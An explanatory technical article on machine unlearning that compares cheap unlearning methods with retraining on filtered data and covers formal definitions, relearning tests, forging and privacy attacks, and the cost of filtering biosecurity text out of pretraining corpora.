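# Retraining on filtered data as the reference standard for unlearning, and what it costs

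## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a model acquired in training, such as one person's medical records, a copyrighted book or the ability to help with a dangerous subject. The surest known method is to take the unwanted material out of the training data and train a new model from scratch on the rest. This is very expensive for a large model, so researchers have spent about a decade looking for cheaper procedures. They often judge those procedures by how close the result comes to the model that retraining would have produced.

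### Why there is nothing to delete

A language model takes a passage of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities using numbers called weights. A small research model has around a hundred million weights, and a commercial one has many billions. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs the model through an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. Fine-tuning continues this process for a much shorter time on a smaller, chosen dataset.

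Even that shorter process can teach a model a lot of new information. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on them for five passes. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, scored out of 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.98.

Getting the authors out again is harder, and the arithmetic of training is the reason. In its simplest form, each adjustment looks like this:

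$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(x_t, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the text at that step, $\ell$ for the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted the text) and $\eta$ for the step size. Adding the term for $x_t$ back at the end does not fully undo its effect, because the gradient at every later step was computed at weights that $x_t$ had already shifted. Cao and Yang made this point about iterative learning in general in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015): if leaving out one sample changes one iteration, all the later iterations may have to be recomputed.

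Erasing a document from a company's disks does not change a model already trained on it, and the model may still reproduce the text. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose weights were enough to recreate accurate addresses and phone numbers from its training data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where an operator can find an entry and delete it. Removing data from a model typically means training a different model that never had the data.

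### Data deletion

Cao and Yang named the process "machine unlearning". Privacy was one of their motives. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had taken down 171,183 links under that ruling. They also worried about attackers who slip bad samples into a malware detector's training data, and about everyday nuisances. For example, a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member then kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after deleting the search record.

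Their solution works well for models that use the training data only through sums. For example, a classifier might estimate how often malicious programs contain some feature by dividing the number of malicious samples with the feature ($N_F$) by the number of all malicious samples ($N$). To forget one malicious sample that has the feature, the operator changes the ratio from $N_F/N$ to $(N_F-1)/(N-1)$, which is exactly what retraining would have given. On a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, forgetting a sample this way took just under a second, while retraining took 26 hours.

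For iterative algorithms, Cao and Yang proposed the looser approach of dropping the sample and resuming training from the old, nearly converged state. They argued that this matches retraining for algorithms that always converge to the same state and for those that could have started from the old state. They expected exceptions to be rare. Large language models seem to be an exception, because pretraining starts from random weights, which could not plausibly match those of a trained model.

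Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email one of them received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data, but thousands of models had already been trained on it. The paper defines a deletion as successful when its result has the same probability distribution as retraining without the withdrawn record. The definition compares distributions because training usually involves chance, so two retraining runs would also differ from each other. The paper also gives two deletion methods for k-means clustering, a simple way of sorting data into groups. On average, they ran more than 100 times faster than redoing the clustering.

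The legal motivation for this work comes mostly from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the right to erasure, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, with exceptions. Machine learning researchers often read it as also covering models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues caution that this reading is still very much open to debate.

In this line of work, the *original model* is the one trained on all the data. The *forget set* is the data to remove, and the *retain set* is the data to keep. To produce the *retrained model*, the developer trains a model of the same design from scratch on the retain set alone. Papers also call this model the oracle, the gold standard or the retain model. *Exact unlearning* meets Ginart and colleagues' standard of an identical distribution, while *approximate unlearning* only aims to come close. *Approximate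 Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the usual justification for approximating, which is that developers can't fully retrain a model every time a request needs a prompt answer. For language models, approximate unlearning nearly always means a short fine-tune, usually without a proof of how close it comes.

Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on questions about 200 invented authors, which gives a clear example of data deletion. The forget set is all the questions about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because the authors appear nowhere else, those questions are the model's only source of information about them. The comparison model takes little compute to make, since only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

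### Capability removal

More recent work uses "unlearning" for a different task. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to rid language models of knowledge that could help people build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Training a model to refuse requests for this knowledge leaves it in place, where a cleverly written prompt may still reach it. To measure whether the knowledge had been removed, they spent over $200,000 assembling 4,157 multiple-choice questions on topics close to the dangerous material.

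Because no list of documents defines "dangerous biology", Li and colleagues gathered a sample, using biology papers from the PubMed database that had served as sources for the questions and, for cybersecurity, a filtered crawl of the code-hosting site GitHub. It hardly matters here whether a given paper was in the model's training data, because the sample stands for a whole subject and the hope is that the effect will spread to the rest of it. The researchers used Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopedia text, as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for this role, but found that a retain set so similar to the forget set risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again.

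Li and colleagues' fine-tuning method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores on its virology and computer-security sections fell a great deal. They did not apply the method to chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

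The retrained model is less clearly defined here than in data deletion, where the forget set contains the person's records that retraining would leave out. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines the retrained model as one trained on the original pretraining data after perfect filtering of everything directly related to the unwanted capability. To apply that definition, someone has to decide what counts as directly related and then find all of it among what may be trillions of tokens.

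The same model can also succeed at one task and fail at the other. Suppose a publisher has a novel removed and the developer retrains without it. The new model may still describe the plot because its training data still includes reviews and summaries. This is a complete success as data deletion, since the developer was free to use those texts, but a failure if the aim was a model that could not describe the plot. Data deletion can also remove skills the developer wants to keep. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model that got better at mathematics from worked solutions its developer had no right to use. Deleting that data properly means losing whatever skill came from it, including on problems that appear nowhere in the forget set.

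Yoon and colleagues conclude that researchers should reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion and find other words for the rest. They argue, in part, that requests to forget a subject are underspecified in a way no algorithm can fix. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, and choosing among these is a policy decision. They accept that "unlearning" could survive as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers and tied each one to a stated guarantee. That seems the more realistic outcome because the wider usage is so settled. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, still tests its method on Li and colleagues' questions, with the same subject corpora to forget and the same Wikitext to retain, and calls the result unlearning.

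### Taking Korean out of a bilingual model

For example, Lee and colleagues pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of English web text and one billion of Korean, then tried to remove its ability to use Korean. The training data for this capability is unusually easy to separate, because documents can be sorted by language.

To retrain, the developer discards the Korean documents, draws new random weights and trains on the English documents, so no training step computes a gradient on a Korean document. The resulting model still outputs probabilities when given Korean text, as it does for any input, but its predictions are poor.

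A short fine-tune instead starts from the original weights and needs far less labelled text. In this setting, the labelled sample was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, or under 200,000 tokens out of two billion. Lee and colleagues tried three common methods, which differ in what they do to the model on Korean text.

*Gradient difference* runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. It minimises

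$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

where both terms are the ordinary prediction loss, so the Korean predictions get worse while the English ones stay good. Without the retain term the method is plain gradient ascent. One weakness is visible in the formula: the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the method has no natural place to stop. Maini and colleagues, who tested gradient difference among four such methods, saw models start to produce gibberish after as few as two passes over the forget set.

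*Maximum entropy* replaces the backwards term with a penalty for any departure from a uniform distribution, so the model is trained to rate every token in its vocabulary as equally likely on Korean text. This makes training more stable, because the penalty can't fall any further once the predictions are uniform. But the retrained model would not make uniform predictions, since a model that has only seen English makes uneven and mostly wrong guesses about Korean.

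*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning*, or RMU, changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next, rather than targeting its outputs directly. It pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction on Korean text and holds them near their original values on English text. The later layers then receive scrambled input whenever the text is Korean. RMU needs little compute because it changes few weights, which is also the explanation given in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025). Li and colleagues introduced the method and also described a variant with a less arbitrary direction. They compared the model's activations on "You are a novice at" some topic with those on "You are an expert at" it, and pushed the activations towards the novice version. Updating three layers was enough, so they could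 apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters.

All three methods can leave a model that predicts Korean badly and English well, so its outputs alone may look much like the retrained model's. The *relearning test* checks whether the Korean is gone by fine-tuning the model on Korean again and measuring how quickly its predictions improve. Lee and colleagues do this at several learning rates and use the fastest recovery as the result, since someone who wanted the capability back would also pick the best setting. A model's *robustness* is the amount of such training it takes to bring the capability back. Robustness is a matter of degree, because any model, including the retrained one, will learn Korean from enough Korean text. But the retrained model has to learn the language more or less from the beginning, while the fine-tuned models recovered it quickly, which suggests that the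 short fine-tune had mostly suppressed the Korean rather than removed it.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is *distillation*, a standard technique in which a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). They used the fine-tuned model as the teacher and started the student from random weights. The student learned English from the teacher, but in the relearning test it learned Korean far more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases nearly as slowly as the retrained model. Distillation didn't require labels for most of the pretraining text, but it did require a separate training run.

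## Why a retrained model is the reference, and what it does not guarantee

In their relearning test, Lee and colleagues compared the other methods against the retrained model. A retrained model can serve as the reference because training data affects a model only through the training steps that use it, and the retrained model was never trained on the forget set. If nobody could tell another model apart from the retrained one, that model must also be free of the forget set's influence.

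It is hard to dispute that data affects a model only through training, and Ginart and colleagues wrote that for many standard models, retraining is the only way to remove a person's data completely. But "never saw the forget set" must also rule out indirect exposure, because the retain set might include text that an older model wrote after training on the forget set.

The premise that the retrained model never saw the forget set is automatically true in data deletion, but in capability removal it is true only if the filter misses nothing. The conclusion also depends on what counts as telling two models apart, which researchers have defined precisely.

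### The formal definitions

Write $D$ for the full training data, $F$ for the forget set and $D \setminus F$ for what remains without it. $\mathrm{Train}(D)$ is the model that comes out of training on $D$. This is a random quantity, like the result of a dice roll. $\mathrm{Unlearn}$ is a procedure that turns a trained model and a forget set into a new model. In these symbols, which follow Yoon and colleagues, exact unlearning requires that, for every $D$ and $F$,

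$$\mathrm{Unlearn}(\mathrm{Train}(D), F) \overset{d}{=} \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution over possible weights. A developer who throws away the original model and retrains meets this condition automatically, because the two sides are then the same procedure.

The relaxed version tolerates a small difference. Let $\Theta'$ be the weights of the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ those of the retrained model. The unlearning is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximate if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

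$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$
$$\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta$$

The set $S$ can stand for any property of a model, such as completing a person's phone number correctly. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare events. Setting both to zero gives the exact definition.

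Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is zero and 1% of retraining runs would produce a model that completes the phone number. Since $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105, unlearning may produce such a model in at most about 1.1% of runs. The second inequality sets the reverse limit, so unlearning must also often produce the kinds of models that retraining would often produce.

$\varepsilon$ also limits how well an observer can tell the two models apart. If the observer receives one of them, chosen by a coin toss, they can be at most 52.5% sure which it is when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and at most 73% sure when $\varepsilon$ is 1.

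*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced this standard as "certified removal", and *Hard to Forget* (2021) states both inequalities. The form comes from differential privacy, a way of training in which adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of the resulting models. A developer who trained this way could leave the model unchanged after a deletion request, since it would already be close enough to a retrained one. But differentially private models can lose a lot of accuracy, even for large $\varepsilon$, so the 2019 paper presents removal methods that don't depend on differential privacy. The methods for linear models add random noise during training, which hides the small error left by the removal step.

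Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with such proofs were designed for supervised learning (predicting a label from labelled examples) and don't carry over directly to generative models.

### Matching outputs is weaker than matching weights

Yoon and colleagues also allow definitions that compare the models' behaviour instead of their weights, but matching the retrained model's outputs doesn't guarantee that a model will relearn the removed subject about as slowly. Having nearly the same distribution of weights does guarantee this, because any procedure later applied to both models, including fine-tuning, will also give nearly the same distribution of results.

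Lee and colleagues tested this in their English and Korean setting. They took the original model, which knew both languages, and trained it to reproduce the retrained model's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. Then they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The matched model relearned Korean quickly, while the retrained model learned it much more slowly. When they trained a network with random weights to match the same outputs, it learned Korean at about the retrained model's speed. They found the same pattern in an arithmetic setting, where the models were supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

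The two students had nearly the same outputs but differed in where their weights came from. So matching outputs on a body of text, even almost perfectly, does not show that a model has lost the influence of the forget set.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove that an image classifier can agree with a retrained model on every training example and still have different internal activations. This difference is weaker evidence than fast relearning that a model retains deleted data, because two networks can produce the same answers through different internal computations even if neither retains that data. To interpret the difference, a researcher has to know how much activations differ between retrained models.

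### One retraining run is a weak standard

Each retrained model is a single draw from the distribution in the formal definitions. Another run would start from different weights and see the examples in a different order, and the hardware might round numbers differently.

Yong and colleagues estimated this spread by removing one class of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and training ten models on the rest with different random seeds. They trained an eleventh model the same way as a check. On images of the removed class, its activations had an average similarity score of only 0.80 with those of the ten, where 1 is a perfect match. A researcher who required a near-perfect match to one of the ten would have rejected the eleventh model, even though it had never seen the class.

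The spread also helps show when something is wrong. A model treated with SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method, got none of the removed class right, like the retrained model. But its activations scored 0.52 against the ten, lower than the original model's 0.58.

Yong and colleagues treat a model that falls outside the range of the retrained models as inconsistent with retraining, but they do not treat falling inside the range as proof of unlearning, because the model may still hold traces that this score does not detect. Ten retraining runs are affordable for a small image classifier but not for a commercial language model, where even one is very expensive.

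Randomness in training also matters outside research. Bogen and colleagues discuss a copyright case in which a developer retrains without the plaintiff's work, shows that the new model still produces something similar, and argues that the work was not the cause. They think this argument is unreliable because copies and derivative works may remain in the training data. The plaintiff's opposite argument, that the output changed once the work was removed, is weak because two models trained on identical data can also give quite different outputs. Retraining several times takes more compute but could help distinguish the effect of removing the work from random variation. It would not solve the problem of copies remaining in the data.

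### Weights do not prove which data a developer used

Someone who has asked for deletion might want evidence that it happened. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the model's weights cannot provide it, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Neural networks usually learn in steps, each using only the average gradient of a minibatch, a small random group of examples. Thudi and colleagues looked for a substitute minibatch that leaves out the deleted example but has almost the same average gradient. They call this forging. If a developer can find a substitute for every step that used the example, they can present a training history that never includes it and ends at the original weights.

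Forging gets easier as minibatches grow. If the updates from single examples have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean $\mu$, then the average update $g_b$ over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2 / b$, and it follows that

$$\Pr\big[\lVert g_b - \mu \rVert \ge r\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b r^2}$$

for any distance $r$. With a large enough $b$, nearly every minibatch gives an update close to $\mu$, so the update says very little about which examples were in it.

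Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each training step they wanted to forge, they drew many random minibatches from the other data and kept the one whose update was closest to the real update. With minibatches of 1,000 examples, the weights after a forged step differed from the recorded weights by about $10^{-6}$. Even when they drew from a fixed pool of 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$.

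This is a problem for retraining as well as for methods that use less compute. A regulator could ask for a log of the retraining run, with the saved weights and the minibatch for each step, and check the calculations by repeating them. The regulator would have to allow some error because hardware rounds numbers differently. A developer who never retrained could take the log of the original run, forge the few steps that used the deleted example and submit it.

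Later work questions how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forging attacks often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a calculation, so a regulator with a strict enough tolerance would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions about the data, the chance of finding a forging example by random sampling is vanishingly small unless someone has engineered the data for that purpose.

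Thudi and colleagues also conclude, more strongly, that approximate unlearning is ill-defined because the original model might already count as unlearned. This seems too strong for the definitions above, which concern probabilities. Some unusual sequence of minibatches from the retain set may lead to the original weights, but that doesn't make those weights a likely result of ordinary training on the retain set. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could choose the minibatches so that the two distributions match, but that would be a different training procedure from the one in the definition, and they accept that constraints on training would rule such cases out.

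Their practical conclusion, that an auditor has to check what the developer actually ran, is better supported. Exact unlearning is a property of a procedure, and one set of weights is a single output of that procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes to do this check with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a calculation ran as claimed, without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two known forging attacks.

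### Comparing the old and new models can expose the deleted record

Even when the developer retrains honestly, the person who asked for deletion can end up with less privacy than before if somebody else has access to the models from both before and after the deletion.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, studied an attacker who wants to know whether a record was in a classifier's original training data and then deleted. This information can be sensitive, for example if the data came from patients with a particular disease. The attacker submits the record to the versions of the classifier from before and after the deletion and compares their output probabilities. To learn how a deletion changes the output, the attacker first trains imitation models on similar data, deletes known records from them, and trains a separate classifier on the models'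 outputs from before and after.

The attack's score is how often it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data, so guessing gives 0.5. On a decision tree that generalised well, the usual attack, which uses only the original model, scored close to 0.5. The attack that uses the models from before and after the deletion scored 0.89, so the deletion exposed a record about which the original model alone had revealed almost nothing.

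Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered the deleted record itself. Their clearest case is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. If $\beta^+$ is the list of weights before the deletion and $\beta^-$ the list after retraining without the record $x$, then

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \alpha x$$

Here $C$ is a matrix that summarises how the features vary together in the training data, and $\alpha$ is a single number. An attacker who multiplies the change in the weights by $C$ gets the deleted record up to scale. The attacker does not know $C$ but can estimate it from public data on similar people.

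The scale is easy to find because regression models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for every record. If the left side is (6, 10, 2) and the last feature is the constant, then $\alpha$ is 2 and the record is (3, 5, 1).

Bertran and colleagues extended the method to other simple models by approximation, and the images they reconstructed from small classifiers looked very similar to the deleted ones. The attacker needs the model's weights from both before and after the deletion, which is more access than Chen and colleagues assumed. But the attack works even against full retraining, which Bertran and colleagues used for every deletion.

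The formal definitions allow this because they compare the new model with a retrained one and place no condition on the old and new models as a pair. Deleting one person's record may also affect people whose data stays in. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that users who request a deletion have often had access to both the old and new models, and compares them to identify retained records. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) sorts records into deleted, retained and never seen, and finds across five unlearning algorithms that unlearning can make retained records easier to identify.

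Differential privacy protects against these comparisons but reduces accuracy, as already mentioned. Chen and colleagues also found that publishing only the predicted label, without probabilities, helped. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a later attack gets around the label-only defense by submitting slightly altered copies of the record, although it takes a lot of computation.

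It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Chen and colleagues and Bertran and colleagues attacked much smaller models, mostly with one record deleted at a time. A new version of a commercial model usually differs from the old one in many ways besides the deleted data, which should make the two harder to compare. However, Chen and colleagues' attack still worked when the owner deleted a group of records or added new ones at the same time.

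### Capabilities can come from the data that remains

A retrained model can be free of the forget set's influence and still do what the developer wanted to prevent, like the model that could still describe a deleted novel from its reviews. Bogen and colleagues give other examples. A model that has learned the format of phone numbers may output a particular number even though every document containing it was removed. A model may also correctly guess the health of someone whose records the developer removed, by combining what it learned about many similar people with the person's address and demographic details in a user's prompt.

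They also describe CommonCanvas, an existing text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so it is in effect a model retrained without them. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked, because the data includes people's own photographs, for instance from trips to Disney World.

A developer could respond by removing more data. To keep an image model from drawing Spiderman, removing the official artwork might not be enough, since pictures of people in Halloween costumes would remain. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might work, but would ruin the model for many other purposes. The developer has to choose what to remove between these extremes, and each choice gives a different retrained model. How close an unlearning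 method comes to the retrained model therefore depends on what the researcher chose to remove.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, because language models can use information there that was not in their training data, an ability called in-context learning. A model that has never seen a certain laboratory protocol may still be able to explain or adapt it once a user pastes it in. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" and conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough to control what a model outputs, so developers will also need content filters. How serious this is depends on how easily a user can find the missing material. Someone who already has the full protocol may gain little from the model, but someone with a few fragments could gain more.

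Yoon and colleagues do not count any of this against the retrained model. They also accept that it may make up wrong answers to questions the original model answered correctly, because models do this when they lack information. Their position is consistent if the goal is to delete data, but a developer worried about weapons could match the retrained model and still be left with the risk.

### Losing the influence is different from resisting relearning

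A model could be more robust than one that never saw the forget set, because how fast a model learns a subject depends on its general skills as well as on any traces of the removed data. Retraining removes the traces but leaves the general skills, which the developer wants to keep. In Lee and colleagues' setting, for instance, the retrained model has learned a good deal from English about how text works, and some of that may help it learn Korean.

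A developer could in principle go further and adjust the weights to make later training on the subject less effective. If this worked, the model would need more fine-tuning than the retrained model to regain the capability. It would also fail the definition of exact unlearning, because anyone could distinguish the two models by fine-tuning both.

When the goal is data deletion, any difference from the retrained model is an error, including extra resistance to relearning. When the goal is capability removal, the retrained model's robustness is a useful benchmark, but a developer would be happy to exceed it if the rest of the model still worked.

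### Choosing a reference when nobody can retrain

Despite these limits, Yoon and colleagues argue that any paper claiming to remove the influence of data should name the reference model it compares against. Without one, researchers tend to measure success by how badly the model answers questions about the forget set. A lower score is not always better, because a retrained model often gets such answers partly right by guessing sensibly or using related material. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero, which looks like perfect forgetting but differs from what retraining would give. They add that several papers have used Maini and colleagues' test about invented authors without its retrained model, so any failure to reproduce the answers counted as success.

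The retrained model is also the reference for broader skills. Unlearning should preserve any skill that the retrained model has. If the unlearned model has a skill that the retrained model lacks, some influence of the forget set remains.

The obvious objection is that hardly anyone can retrain a large language model to check a method. The computing cost may be too high, and the original training code or the records of where the data came from may be unavailable. Yoon and colleagues reply that this doesn't change what the claim means. They ask researchers to use the best available proxy and to explain what it does and does not approximate, and they suggest three:

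- If the forget set entered during fine-tuning, repeat only the fine-tuning without it.
- Retrain a smaller model and study the method there.
- Use the strongest saved copy of the model from before the forget set entered training.

Repeating the fine-tuning seems the most convincing of these proxies, because it actually retrains the only stage that used the data. It doesn't help with pretraining data, where most knowledge of a dangerous subject would come from. Retraining a smaller model can cover pretraining data, but the researcher then has to assume that the result carries over to the larger one. An earlier copy of the model lacks not only the forget set but also everything else learned after that copy was saved, so it is a fair comparison only if the forget set arrived late in training. If no proxy is good enough, Yoon and colleagues would have researchers claim only that the model no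 longer discloses the material.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) observes that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, and instead uses a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test on the model's outputs. This condition, together with a requirement that the model stays useful, implies a form of approximate unlearning relative to the retrained model. The auditor would not have to retrain a model, but a test on outputs would have trouble with cases like Lee and colleagues' matched model, whose outputs gave no sign of how quickly it would relearn Korean.

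## Labelling the corpus and filtering it

To train a model without a given subject, a developer first has to find the text about it. In data deletion, this may only mean looking up one person's records. In capability removal, there is no list of the relevant documents, and the training data can run to hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. Developers therefore label a small sample, train a classifier that takes little compute to run, and remove whatever it flags in the rest. Mistakes at this stage affect the retrained model and therefore every comparison with it.

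The most detailed public account is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights (also called parameters) from scratch, some on all the data and others on a version without text on topics close to biological weapons. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web pages. A second stage, called annealing, used another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions.

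### Defining the subject

O'Brien and colleagues used Li and colleagues' biosecurity questions as their definition of dangerous biology, and set out to remove the knowledge those questions test, such as how researchers modify viruses. They acknowledge that a real product would need a more careful boundary, because the same knowledge often has both good and bad uses.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep the neighbouring parts of biology. Their written definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology, but excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They based it mostly on the topics in the medical exams they used for testing. Someone else could reasonably include psychiatry, and would end up with a different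 retrained model.

Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than for others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They guess that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data. A model does not need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, so there may be no small set of documents to remove.

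### Labelling a sample

O'Brien and colleagues took their first labelled examples from two sets of biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected: 24,453 on the unwanted topics and 66,360 on general biology. The general papers matter as much as the unwanted ones, because dangerous virology is harder to tell from ordinary biology than from unrelated text such as a recipe.

Nearly all of these examples are scientific papers, while a web corpus also contains lecture transcripts, news stories and exam questions. A classifier that had only seen papers might miss the same knowledge in another form, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite each unwanted paper three times, in the style of a lecture, an exam or an article. They added texts on cybersecurity, physics, law and other subjects as examples of what to keep. They also had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model, label about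 75,000 documents from the web corpus.

The resulting training set had 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 were unwanted. Only 15,231 of the unwanted documents were original papers from the expert collection. Another 45,801 were rewrites, and 6,485 were web documents that Llama had labelled.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

Running even a small classifier on 410 million documents takes a lot of computing power, so the pipeline begins with a keyword search. O'Brien and colleagues asked Llama to extract technical terms from the 15,231 papers and then to confirm that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178, from "filoviruses" to much broader ones like "bioinformatics".

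Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus without further checks. They made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The other 8.42%, about 34.5 million documents, can go on to a second stage.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a language model that reads a passage in both directions, on the 198,184 labelled documents. The resulting classifier outputs the probability that a text is unwanted. Because it can read only 8,192 tokens at a time, they split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

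O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so a score of just over 1% was enough to remove a document. They preferred a low threshold because they were more worried about missing unwanted text than about losing useful text. At this setting, the pipeline removed 4.96% of the annealing documents. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

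They compared two main filters. The strong filter removes every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats pretraining data the same way, but in annealing it keeps flagged documents if the classifier clears them. An appendix also reports a filter that uses the classifier in both stages.

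Filtering removed 8% of the corpus, and a model trained on less text may be worse for that reason alone, so O'Brien and colleagues kept the total at 550 billion tokens for every model. They replaced the removed text with documents that the keyword list had flagged but ModernBERT had approved, which also kept the share of scientific text about the same. This makes sense for capability removal, but the filtered model saw some retained documents more than once, so it does not exactly match the formal definition of retraining on $D \setminus F$.

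The table gives their results as percentages. Random guessing scores 25% on both biosecurity tests. The multiple-choice test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the separate-answer test, the model never sees the choices side by side. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

| Filter | Biosecurity, multiple choice | Biosecurity, answers scored separately | General average |
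|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Keyword list in both stages (strong) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in annealing (weak) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| Keyword list and classifier in both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |

All three filters lowered the separate-answer score to about chance, but left the multiple-choice score 9 or 10 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the difference. The two general averages that were higher than the unfiltered model's are weak evidence of a real improvement. Most of the gain comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, and it might not recur in another training run.

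### What the labelling costs

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter for every token, while running a classifier takes about 2. Suppose the model has $N$ parameters, the classifier has $n$, and the classifier reads a share $s$ of a corpus of $D$ tokens. Then filtering costs this fraction of the training run:

$$\frac{2n \cdot sD}{6ND} = \frac{s\,n}{3N}$$

ModernBERT-Large has 395 million parameters. By the formula, running it on 8.42% of the corpus for a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes 0.16% of the compute needed to train that model. Without the keyword list, it would have to read the whole corpus, which would take 1.9%. Running Llama 3.3 70B on the whole corpus would take about 3.4 times the training compute, so it makes sense that O'Brien and colleagues used Llama only on a sample.

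Their published figure for filtering both stages with the classifier is 0.83% of training compute, about five times the formula's answer. Their own breakdown explains most of the gap:

| Step | FLOP | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic text with Llama | $1.33 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.42% |
| Labelling with Llama | $4.45 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.14% |
| Training ModernBERT | $6.08 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.02% |
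| Running ModernBERT on pretraining data | $6.92 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.22% |
| Running ModernBERT on annealing data | $7.77 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.02% |

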